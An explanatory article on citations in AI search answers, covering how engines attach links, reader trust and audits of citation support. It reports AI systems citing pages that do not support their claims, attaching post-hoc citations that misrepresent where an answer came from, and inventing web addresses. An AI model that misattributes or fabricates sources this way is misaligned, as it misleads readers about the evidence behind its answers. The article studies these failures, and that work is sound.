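# Citations in AI search answers: do more sources make an answer more trustworthy?

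## What is an AI answer engine, and what does relying on one involve?

An AI answer engine is a system that searches for documents and writes a single answer with links to them. The one people encounter most often is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary results of a Google search. Perplexity and ChatGPT with search work the same way. A deep research agent is an answer engine that searches in many rounds and writes a long report. In all of these products, a citation is a link that the engine attaches to a statement and presents as its source.

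The links in an AI answer resemble the references in an encyclopedia article, and readers may well treat them the same way. An answer with ten links could be more likely to be true than an answer with none, or it could just look more likely to be true.

### From a list of documents to one answer

A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The ranking influences readers, but they still choose which page to open, see who published it and decide between pages that disagree. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the newer habit of asking an AI assistant, which writes an answer from web sources. These assistants usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents that match the question and adds them to the input of a language model, a program that produces text, before the model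 writes the answer. Products differ in how they attach links to particular sentences.

Suppose Ana wants to know whether the town swimming pool opens on Easter Monday. A list of search results would offer her the council's page, a local newspaper and a discussion forum. She would probably pick the council's page, and she might notice that its timetable dates from last year. An answer engine instead gives her one sentence, "The pool opens at 9 a.m. on Easter Monday", and three links. Ana now relies on the engine to choose among the pages and check their dates. It may not do either, and she sees only the result.

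### How often people meet these answers

In May 2026, AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, had over 1 billion, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. By July, Google had combined the two into one search experience, as Pichai reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). These figures don't measure how often each user gets an AI answer.

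For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries in question form (those whose first word was one of fifteen, such as "who", "how" or "is") and 9.5% for the rest. Among questions, it was 84.3% for those starting with "how" and 47.9% for those starting with "who". The share also varied by subject, at 46.1% for hobbies and leisure, 26.6% for health and 7.5% for politics.

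The 13.7% covers only trending queries, those in which interest is high or has suddenly risen, so it is not the share of all Google searches that produce an AI answer. Just over half of these queries concerned sport, where overviews were fairly rare, and all were sent from one location in the United States. The gap between questions and other queries is probably more reliable. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, had earlier taken 11,372 queries from collections of real searches and run them in seven countries. They got AI answers for 49% of questions, 16% of statements and 4% of navigational queries, which people type to reach a particular site. The two samples differ too much for 49% and 64.7% to show a rising trend, but in both, questions produced AI answers far more often than other queries did.

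People may also be phrasing searches in ways that bring up more AI answers. Pichai said in October 2026 that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). In Xu and colleagues' data, longer queries brought up an overview more often even among those that were not questions, rising from 9.9% of one-word queries to 38.7% of those with six or more words. If people start using longer queries in ordinary search too, they should see more overviews even if Google doesn't change its rules.

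Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that 60% of them said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure. The share who said they read them was 72% among people under 30 and 38% among those 65 and over. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries and found that 54% recalled seeing an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the previous week. Recall is a weak measure of exposure, since some people will have read a summary without realising that AI wrote it.

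### Depending on the pages and on the engine

Ana has never seen the pool's staff rota, so if she comes to believe that the pool opens on Easter Monday, she is relying on what other people know. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief for reasons that someone or something else has but the believer lacks.

The standard account is by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*. He begins with things that he believes without possessing the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He then sets out the structure with two people and a proposition, p. A has evidence for p. B has none, but B does have good reasons to think that A has looked into the matter and has evidence. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe p, though reasons of an odd sort, because they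 show only that A knows what A is talking about. They add nothing to the case for p itself, which is exactly as strong after B hears of A's evidence as it was before. And a chain of such appeals has to end with somebody who holds the evidence, or else the whole chain is unsound. (Hardwig concedes in a footnote that one could quarrel over the word "evidence". Even so, he maintains, B's reasons hang on A's.)

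Hardwig did not attribute this to laziness. His main example is a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom, he says, would not know how a given number in such an article was produced. Nobody could have done the experiment alone. He also remarks that most footnotes that cite references are appeals to authority. An answer engine's links are similar, since they also refer the reader to reasons given elsewhere.

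B may also rely on a third party, C, for an opinion of A. For example, a patient who cannot judge cardiologists may ask the family doctor which one is good. In Hardwig's view, consulting C extends B's dependence and perhaps refines it.

The reader of a cited answer is in much the same position. Ana depends on the pages because their writers know, or should know, the opening hours and she does not. She also depends on the engine, which chose those pages from a great many and summarized them in its own words. The engine is roughly in C's position, although Hardwig's C is a person with grounds for an opinion about A, and it is far from clear that an answer engine has grounds for anything. Whether or not it does, Ana needs a sound selection and a faithful summary, and the answer on her screen gives her little to judge either by.

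Web search users have always depended on someone else to rank pages, but a list of results leaves the competing pages in view. With an AI Overview, scrolling down to the results is only a partial remedy, because Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same query. Those domains scored slightly higher than the others on the researchers' measure of credibility. But Google evidently uses different criteria to select an overview's sources and the first-page results, and a reader cannot work out one from the other.

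Relying on the summary is mostly new, and a reader can stop relying on it for a given statement by opening the link. Ana can read the council's timetable herself. She will still be relying on the council and on the engine's selection of sources. If the engine passed over a notice that the pool has closed for repairs, she won't find it among the links. Hardwig thought it is often rational to defer to experts, but whether it is rational to defer to an answer engine is a separate question.

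### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In research on these systems, trust is a reader's attitude that an answer can be believed. Researchers usually measure it with ratings. For example, Li and Aral asked people how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, then combined the five ratings into one score. Reliance is acting on the answer. Ana trusts the answer about the pool if she believes it, and relies on it if she drives there.

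Trust and reliance usually go together, but not always. If the pool is five minutes away, Ana may go despite her doubts. If she is taking thirty schoolchildren by coach, she may still phone to check even when she is fairly confident. Trust ratings alone therefore don't reliably show what people will do, but they do carry some information. Li and Aral report that participants who trusted AI search results more also spent less time evaluating them.

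An answer's trustworthiness is how far it deserves belief, which depends on its accuracy and support, not on whether readers trust it. About half of the people who come across AI search answers trust them, according to the Reuters Institute. Because that figure measures readers' trust, it doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or well supported.

Calibrated trust is higher for answers that are more likely to be right and lower for those that are less likely. Suppose the engine gets ordinary weekday opening hours right 95 times in 100 and holiday hours only 60 times in 100. Ana's trust is calibrated if she is more confident about an ordinary Tuesday than about Easter Monday. Overtrust is more trust in an answer than its accuracy warrants, so Ana overtrusts the Easter Monday answer if she feels 90% sure of it. Her trust can be calibrated and still be too high. If she is 99% sure about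 the Tuesday and 90% sure about Easter Monday, she ranks the answers correctly but is too confident in both. A warning label that made her more doubtful of every answer would reduce her overtrust but wouldn't help her tell good answers from bad ones.

### Many links, and what it takes to support a statement

Source stacking is the practice of attaching or listing many sources, whether or not each adds evidence. The term doesn't imply an intent to mislead. The median AI Overview that Xu and colleagues collected had eight references, and the longest list had 32. Lists of that length may contain a lot of evidence or very little. Ana's three links might lead to the council's timetable, a newspaper that copied the timetable and a listings site that copied the newspaper. If the council mistyped the hour, all three pages repeat the mistake. Sources are independent when a common origin doesn't explain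 their errors, so their agreement is additional evidence. A lifeguard's post about working the Easter shift would be closer to an independent source. A long list may include several independent sources.

A page supports a statement if the statement is stated or implied there, even if it is false. Researchers use two measures of how well an answer's citations support its statements. Citation precision (some papers call it citation accuracy) is the share of citations whose page supports the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support.

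Suppose Ana's answer grows to three statements, about the opening hour, the ticket price and the café, with four links. Two links follow the opening hour, but only one supports it. The price link supports its statement, and the café link leads to a page that does not mention a café. Precision is two out of four and recall is two out of three. If the engine adds another link that supports the opening hour, precision rises to three out of five, but recall stays at two out of three because the café statement still has no supporting source.

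### Four questions about one answer

People who ask whether an AI answer is "well sourced" may be asking whether it is true, whether the cited pages support it, whether those pages are reliable, or whether readers believe it. Any one of these can be true when the other three are false. In each case below, the engine writes that the pool opens at 9 a.m. on Easter Monday and gives one link.

| What happens | True? | Supported? | Page reliable? | Believed? |
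|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pool opens at 9. The link leads to a forum full of stale rumours, with nothing about Easter. Ana doubts the answer. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The pool is closed. Somebody on the same forum wrote that it would open at 9 that day. Ana doubts the answer. | No | Yes | No | No |
| The pool is closed. The link leads to the council's current timetable, which lists it as closed. Ana doubts the answer and does not look. | No | No | Yes | No |
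| The pool is closed. The link leads to the forum, which has nothing about Easter. Ana believes the answer and drives there. | No | No | No | Yes |

The four are logically separate but connected in practice. If a reliable page supports a statement, the statement is probably true, which is the main reason for wanting citations. A reliable page that does not contain the statement is no evidence for it, and a page that does contain it is only as good evidence as the page is reliable. Even when a reliable page contains the statement, the statement can be false, for instance if a pump breaks down on Sunday night.

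These mismatches also occur in real answers. Xu and colleagues found an overview that described Artemis II, a crewed space mission, as orbiting the Moon, while the cited material described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In weather searches, by contrast, many of the temperatures they marked as unsupported were probably correct when Google displayed them. The overviews used Google's live data, but the cited weather pages had changed by the time the researchers fetched them. Across the whole collection, the researchers scored the credibility of the cited sites separately from how well the pages supported the overviews, and found the two largely independent. This suggests that an engine that cited only excellent sites would still make statements that those sites do not contain.

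## How do citations get into an answer, and how are they displayed?

In its guide for developers, Google traces one question about the men's European football championship, "Who won the euro 2024?", from the user's query to the finished answer with links. Most answer engines follow similar steps but differ in how they attach links to sentences.

### From a question to a cited answer

The model first decides whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it rewrites the question as one or more search queries, in this case "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and "who won euro 2024". A broader question produces more varied queries. Google calls this query fan-out in its advice to website owners, and gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. The user doesn't choose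 these queries, which limit what the answer can contain.

The search system then fetches matching pages. AI Overviews use Google's ordinary search index and ranking systems, its Knowledge Graph (a database of facts) and a custom version of its Gemini model, as Xu and colleagues explain. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has its own index. In its *Web Search*, the model receives a title, an address and a snippet for each result, and can reword its query and search again if the results fall short. Reasoning models using OpenAI's search tool can also open a page and search for words within it.

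AI search tools sometimes cite pages that were themselves written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated.

Many systems next cut the pages into passages and rank those. Companies disclose little about how they choose and process web content, as Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, but researchers who build their own systems describe this stage in detail. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and put the page's title at the start of each. For every question, a keyword-matching program picked 30 passages, a second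 program reordered them, and only the top five went to the language model.

The system puts the remaining passages in the model's input, along with the question and instructions. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) numbered five passages and told their models to answer only from those, end each sentence with exactly one passage number, and reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search material, but warns that this setting doesn't guarantee a particular number of sources. With Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude models can write and run code that filters the results before they enter the input.

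The model then writes its answer, "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final", and adds a sentence about Spain's record fourth title. It can draw on the passages, its training data, or both, and a reader can't tell which from the wording.

Along with the text, Google's system returns a list of pages, in this example one from aljazeera.com and one from uefa.com, and a map that matches stretches of text to pages. The map matches the first sentence to the Al Jazeera page and the second to both pages. The developer's program then inserts links at the end of each stretch. In a fuller example in the same guide, the two sentences about a football result carry eight links to five different pages.

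### Three ways of attaching a link

Some models, such as xAI's Grok, write the citation marker as they write the sentence. According to xAI's *Citations*, Grok inserts numbered links into its text and controls when and where they appear, so switching the feature on doesn't guarantee a citation in every answer. Such a marker shows that the model referred to that page at that point. The page may well have shaped the sentence, since the model normally has material from it in its input. But the marker is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it can be wrong in the same ways. Strauss and colleagues found numbered markers with no corresponding source in some answers from Gemini and in fewer from Perplexity's Sonar models.

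Other systems finish the answer and then match its sentences to pages. Wallat and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the model answers from its training alone, and the system then looks for evidence. In the other, the model reads retrieved passages before it writes, but the system runs a separate search to find pages to cite. In both versions, a link means only that the system matched the page to the sentence. Readers can't tell from the link where the sentence came from, and the cited page may never have been in the model's input.

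Some researchers try to recover that information after the answer is written. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace a finished sentence back to its sources through signals inside the model, such as attention patterns, which show how strongly the model weighted different parts of its input. These methods need a second round of computation. Google's developer interface also adds links to finished text, but its guide doesn't explain how Google matches text to pages. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the matches reflect anything about how the model wrote the answer.

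An interface can also list the retrieved pages without tying them to any sentence. OpenAI gives developers a complete list of the URLs the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of inline citations. xAI provides a similar list and notes that it includes pages the model examined and found irrelevant. A page's presence on such a list shows only that the system came across it. These lists are the least informative of the three for someone counting sources, but only they can show what the model read and left out.

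### Support is not the same as use

If the model's training data included news reports from July 2024, it could name Spain as the winner without reading any page. If the system then attaches the Al Jazeera report, the link supports the statement, and a reader who opens it will find the score, but the statement didn't come from that report.

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for when a model produces an answer from its training and then cites a passage that fits. They count a citation as faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected what the model wrote, so a citation can support a statement without being faithful.

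Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One passage states that the capital is Berlin, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model cites the passage about the capital, the output doesn't show whether the answer came from that passage or from the model's training. If it cites the nightlife passage, which mentions Berlin but doesn't say it is the capital, it was probably just matching words.

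How the model reached its answer seems to matter little for a football score, as long as the cited Al Jazeera report says that Spain won. It matters more in law and medicine, the fields Wallat and colleagues have in mind, where a reader may be unable to judge whether a long document supports a claim and so takes the citation as a sign that the system worked from the document.

A system that looks for sources after the answer is written may also select only pages that support it. Suppose the model writes that Ana's swimming pool opens at 9 a.m. on Easter Monday, and the system then looks for a supporting page. It may pass over the council's timetable, which lists the pool as closed, and cite a forum post that gives the opening time as 9. If the model had read the timetable first, it could have written something else. Finding a match afterwards rules out statements that no page supports, but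 doesn't account for pages that contradict the answer.

Citing afterwards can do rather well, though, if the only test is whether the sources support the claims. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared four methods that cite while writing with four that cite afterwards. All but one of the eight methods used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The researchers measured coverage, the share of the correct citations listed in a dataset that appeared in the answer, and correctness, which combines that share with citation precision.

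On a set of general questions, the most advanced method of adding citations after writing reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, against 37% and 21% for its counterpart that cites while writing. On a set of factual claims, citing while writing had higher correctness (94% against 75%) but much lower coverage (27% against 74%). The two approaches barely differed on scientific texts. Two university library specialists who judged samples of the output found every claim properly backed in 78% of the outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing.

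These figures don't settle which approach is preferable, because the methods differed in more than timing and a newer or larger model might handle markers better. They do show that links can support an answer more reliably even if they reveal nothing about how the model reached it.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Xu and colleagues compared claims in AI Overviews with the cited pages and found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. This kind of comparison cannot detect post-rationalization, so Wallat and colleagues tried to provoke it. They reasoned that if irrelevant additions to the input leave the answer unchanged, a faithful citation shouldn't change either.

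Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to give cited answers, on real search questions. They took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. When they added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of the cases where the new answer repeated the original statement. The figure was 57% for passages that the model had earlier marked as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else.

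The 55% for Command R+ is hard to interpret because the experiment did not measure how often the model would have cited those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added that comparison when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The comparison mattered a lot for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, it had cited them 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected only passages it cited.

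The effect also held for passages that were retrieved but not cited. The comparison rate for these is zero by design, since the model had not cited the passage for that sentence before the words were added. Qwen moved its citation to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. The rate was 2.9% on a fourth set, which used other web text and is closest to what an answer engine reads. Khan and Bhuyan couldn't tell whether the web text or the longer answers in that set explained the lower rate.

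In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

Khan and Bhuyan show that a few matching words can move a citation away from a page that contains the fact, but their percentages don't estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized. A citation that stayed where it was may still have been added to an answer the model already had. When a citation moved, the model may only have been following its instructions, since it was told to answer from the passages and the planted words are in the passage. Khan and Bhuyan raise this second possibility, but they didn't check the cases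 by hand.

They also tested whether training for correct answers helps, using three search agents built from the same Qwen model and rewarded during training for correct final answers. None was measurably better than the original model, and one, R-Search, was 3.0 percentage points worse on the web-text set. The test could easily have missed a change smaller than about seven points, and it gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search. Still, the result is what one would expect, since the training did not penalize wrong citations.

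Commercial developers describe their citations as showing where an answer used a source. OpenAI says one of its interfaces gives the positions in the text "where those sources were used". Anthropic tells developers who supply their own search results that citations appear on the parts of Claude's answer that draw on those results. The planting tests covered other companies' models, so they neither confirm nor refute these descriptions.

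### Pages without credit and answers without a search

Strauss and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a model reads a page but doesn't cite it. They analysed about 14,000 answers that 11 search-equipped models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave in March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' responses to the same query. The researchers counted the pages in each model's search log and the pages it cited.

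| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the search log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |

GPT-4o's close match is probably misleading. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs to include only the pages it cited, and 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that weren't in the logs. Gemini's 92% may partly reflect how the answers reached LMArena rather than what people saw in Google's own products, because Google's developer interface returns the text without links and leaves the developer to insert them.

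The researchers call the gap between pages read and pages cited "exploitation" because they are concerned about publishers losing credit and income. Whether the gap is a reason to doubt an answer depends on what the uncited pages said. They may have been irrelevant, repeated a cited page, or contradicted the answer. Only contradictions would be a reason for doubt, and the counts don't show which uncited pages were contradictions.

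When different models answered the same query, they added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each extra page they visited. Strauss and colleagues attribute this difference to design choices such as how much search material the model receives. If they are right, two answers to the same question can have different numbers of links because of the product's settings rather than the evidence.

Some answers were written without a search. All the models could search, but 15.6% of the answers had no page visits in the log, though incomplete logs may account for part of that. Those models are now old, but with OpenAI's current main interface the model can still skip the search, and developers can restrict it to stored copies of pages. Skipping the search would probably do no harm in the Euro 2024 example, since the result won't change, but it could produce the wrong opening hours for this Easter.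 AWS says that its model tells the user when the search results don't support an answer and doesn't fill the gap from training data, but this describes intended rather than measured behaviour.

### What appears on the screen

The most compact display is an inline numeral. Grok numbers its sources from 1 and reuses a number when a source recurs, so a reader can see when several statements cite the same page. Unlike a numeral, a named chip (a small button with the site's name or icon) shows who published the page.

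In May 2026, Google added hover previews to its AI answers on desktop computers. When a reader holds the pointer over an inline link, the preview shows the name of the site or the title of the page. People may hesitate to click when they aren't sure where a link leads, according to Budaraju (2026) in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. In Budaraju's example, an answer about renewing a passport, the preview shows the name of the US Department of State. The same update placed more links beside the text they relate to and labelled links to publications the reader subscribes to.

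Quoted passages let a reader compare the page's words with the answer's. Google now shows short quotations from forums and social media, with the name of the writer or the community. In 2025, Anthropic's search tool supplied up to 150 characters of the page's text with each citation. That is enough for the score of a football final, but it could easily leave out a qualification in the next paragraph.

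A source panel lists the pages beside or below the answer. It has room for titles and descriptions, but readers can't tell which page goes with which statement unless the text has matching numbers. Google also ends many AI answers with suggestions for further reading. For example, someone who asks how cities have added green space might see a link to a case study of a stream restoration in Seoul. A reader who mistakes such links for sources will overestimate how many pages the answer is based on.

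The broadest comparison of these displays is *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (April 2026). Ouyang and Narechania put 30 questions to nine systems (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Hunyuan, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen) and examined the 1,517 references in the answers. The data are from the first week of July 2025, and the products have changed since.

| Design choice | Number of systems, out of nine |
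|---|---|
| Where references appear | In the text 9, sidebar 6, footer 5, header 2 |
| What a reference shows | Web address 8, icon 7, text 7, number 5 |
| Element that holds it | Button 6, dropdown 5, tooltip 5, popover 4, card 3 |
| What the reader can do | Click 9, hover 7, highlight text 3 |

All nine systems placed references in the text, and most repeated or expanded them elsewhere. Inline references are easy to find but can clutter the answer, while a sidebar or footer keeps the text readable but makes the references less prominent. Ouyang and Narechania concluded that no single arrangement was best. In a trial with 12 students, few opened the references in any of the systems.

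The number of references per answer varied widely between models. ChatGPT averaged 9.5, Hunyuan averaged 4.0, and DeepSeek averaged 2.1. Claude gave exactly ten every time, even when the researchers repeated each question five times. They suspect a fixed setting, in which case the number didn't depend on how much evidence a question needed.

Ouyang and Narechania also scored each reference from 1 to 4 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. ChatGPT and Claude had the highest average total, at 15.48 out of 20, and Hunyuan the lowest, at 11.65. But DeepSeek ranked first on authority, despite giving the fewest references. Qwen ranked second on authority but last on relevance, accuracy and objectivity. Dead or invented links may explain part of Qwen's low score, because they automatically received the lowest mark for relevance and accuracy.

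One researcher did the scoring and agreed the results with the other, and 30 questions is a small sample, so minor differences between systems mean little. The relevance score measured how well a page fit the question, so a page could earn full marks without containing the statement beside its link.

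## How often does a cited page support the statement it is attached to?

Researchers have compared cited pages with the statements they are attached to across several generations of answer engines. They have found support rates from below 40% to above 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they checked.

### What an audit counts

An audit first splits an answer into pieces that a judge can assess one at a time. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) treated each sentence as one statement. Xu and colleagues, in their study of AI Overviews, used a language model to split sentences further into single claims that make sense on their own. For example, one overview about the 2026 NFL draft opened with a sentence giving the dates, the city and the two main venues. The model split it into one claim about the dates and city and another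 about the venues, and it extracted 13 claims from the whole overview.

The auditors then match each piece to its citations, download the cited pages and ask a person or a language model whether the pages support it. From these judgments they can calculate citation recall and citation precision. Liu and colleagues define them like this:

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need support

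Citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that each support only part of a statement but together support all of it. Suppose an answer states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page about the heart and another about cholesterol. The two pages support the whole sentence only in combination, so both count towards P. If the answer also cited a page that covered both benefits, only that page would count, and it would count towards F.

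Under this definition, almost every statement in an answer needs support, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". The exceptions are mostly the engine's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

In one of Liu and colleagues' worked examples, an answer has three statements and eight citations. The citations support all three statements, so recall is 100%, but only three of the eight citations count, so precision is 37.5%. An engine that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Researchers sometimes combine the two measures in their harmonic mean, F1, which is low if either measure is low. In the worked example, F1 is about 55%.

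### How far judges agree

Liu and colleagues used 34 human judges and, to check their consistency, had three of them assess each of 250 answers. Any two agreed at least 82% of the time on every kind of judgment. That is good agreement for such a task, but in a fair number of cases, whether a citation passes still depends on who judges it.

Human judges are too slow to check tens of thousands of claims, so most newer audits use a language model as the judge. Xu and colleagues tested theirs on 100 claims, 20 for each of the five labels it could give. Two people relabelled the claims and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). After they settled their differences, the model's labels matched theirs on 98 of the 100 claims. The model judged the other two too generously. Its accuracy was 95.6% when weighted by how common each label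 was.

Those are strong results from a small sample. If the model got 10% of the claims under one label wrong, a sample of 20 would still show no errors about one time in eight. The two people also worked from the references the model had matched to each claim, so they may have missed a supporting sentence that the model had overlooked.

Splitting the answer into claims can also introduce errors. In a check of 100 overviews, only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts. The NFL overview names four broadcasters, but its list of claims leaves out one of them, ESPN. Nobody knows whether the missed facts had better or worse support than the rest.

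### Four engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues found that, on average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers. They tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023, when ChatGPT did not yet give inline citations. They put 1,450 queries to each engine, including old Google searches, how-to searches, debate topics, new questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford.

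| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat's recall was low because it often gave no citations. Recall also varied by type of question. It was 63.4% for Google searches that had a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for the All Souls questions, which generally have no ready-made answer on any web page.

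Before checking each answer's citations, the judges also rated how helpful and informative the answer was. The engines with less accurate citations got higher ratings, with a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness. That correlation is based on only four data points, one average for each engine, so a fifth engine could have changed it a lot.

Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to some engines copying from their sources. One of the All Souls questions was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat found pages about biological evolution and copied sentences from them almost word for word, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question. Engines that departed further from their sources could write something that sounded more relevant. If they are right, the pattern depends on engines copying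 badly chosen passages and may well have weakened since 2023. But readers could still find an answer very helpful (the average rating was 4.50 out of 5) when about half of its sentences lacked full support.

### AI Overviews in 2026

Xu and colleagues' 55,393 queries produced 7,583 overviews. Of these, 7,491 contained at least one claim and cited at least one page that the researchers could read. Those 7,491 overviews contained 98,020 claims. The researchers used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning as the judge. The model received each overview's claims with the text of the cited pages and gave every claim one of five labels.

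| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. One page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony. |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS. The pages name other sellers. |
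| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. The pages describe a loop around it. |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. One page gives 2023. |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Omission was the most common failure, about 2.6 times as frequent as contradiction. A claim that the cited pages omit may still be true. AXS may sell Coachella tickets, for example, but the reader can't confirm it from the links provided.

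Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, so even a fairly low rate of unsupported claims affected most of them. In 58.1% of overviews, at least one claim lacked support. Fewer than half of the claims had support in only 205 overviews (2.7%), including 64 in which none did.

The 11.0% is probably too high, because the researchers couldn't reliably download pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the references. A claim that came from a YouTube video, for example, would look unsupported. When the researchers assumed that these pages supported every omitted or incorrect claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims fell to about 5.3%. That assumption is extremely generous, and the true figure probably lies between 5.3% and 11.0%.

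Changes to live weather pages also inflated the rate of unsupported claims, and only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support. The education, technology and shopping categories had the same problem to a lesser degree. With the affected overviews in those three categories removed, the share of supported claims was between 85.9% and 94.8% in every category except climate, and health had the highest share.

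The audit was lenient in one respect, because Grok compared each claim with all the pages the overview cited, not just the page linked beside it. A claim could therefore pass even if its own link led to the wrong page. The 89.0% support rate is closer to recall than to precision, and a reader who checks only the link beside a claim may find support less often.

More credible sources did not reliably support claims better. The cited sports pages scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited health pages (0.748 against 0.737 on a scale from 0 to 1), but 94.8% of health claims were supported, while the share for sports was close to the overall average. This makes sense if the errors arise when the model writes its summary. However, the credibility scores covered only about 60% of the references and come from ratings of news sites.

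Overviews also change often. When the same query produced an overview on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%. The percentages above describe Google's system over 40 days, so a reader can't infer much from them about any single overview.

### Links that lead nowhere

Some citations can't be checked against a statement because the link doesn't lead to a page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to separate addresses that had stopped working from those that had never existed. They looked up each link that failed in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called the address stale if the archive had a copy; otherwise, they assumed the model had made it up and called it hallucinated.

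Across ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, between 5.4% and 18.5% of the cited web addresses failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% counted as hallucinated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest hallucination rate, and the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. For four of OpenAI's search models, the archive had no copy of any failed address. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote addresses that did not come from search results.

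The two deep research agents had a combined hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. But Google's Gemini agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the search models, so the problem seems to lie in how Google built its agent rather than in deep research itself.

In a second test, three models answered expert-written questions from 32 fields. The share of addresses that failed was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, the share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's highest failure rate was in healthcare and medicine, at 17.4%.

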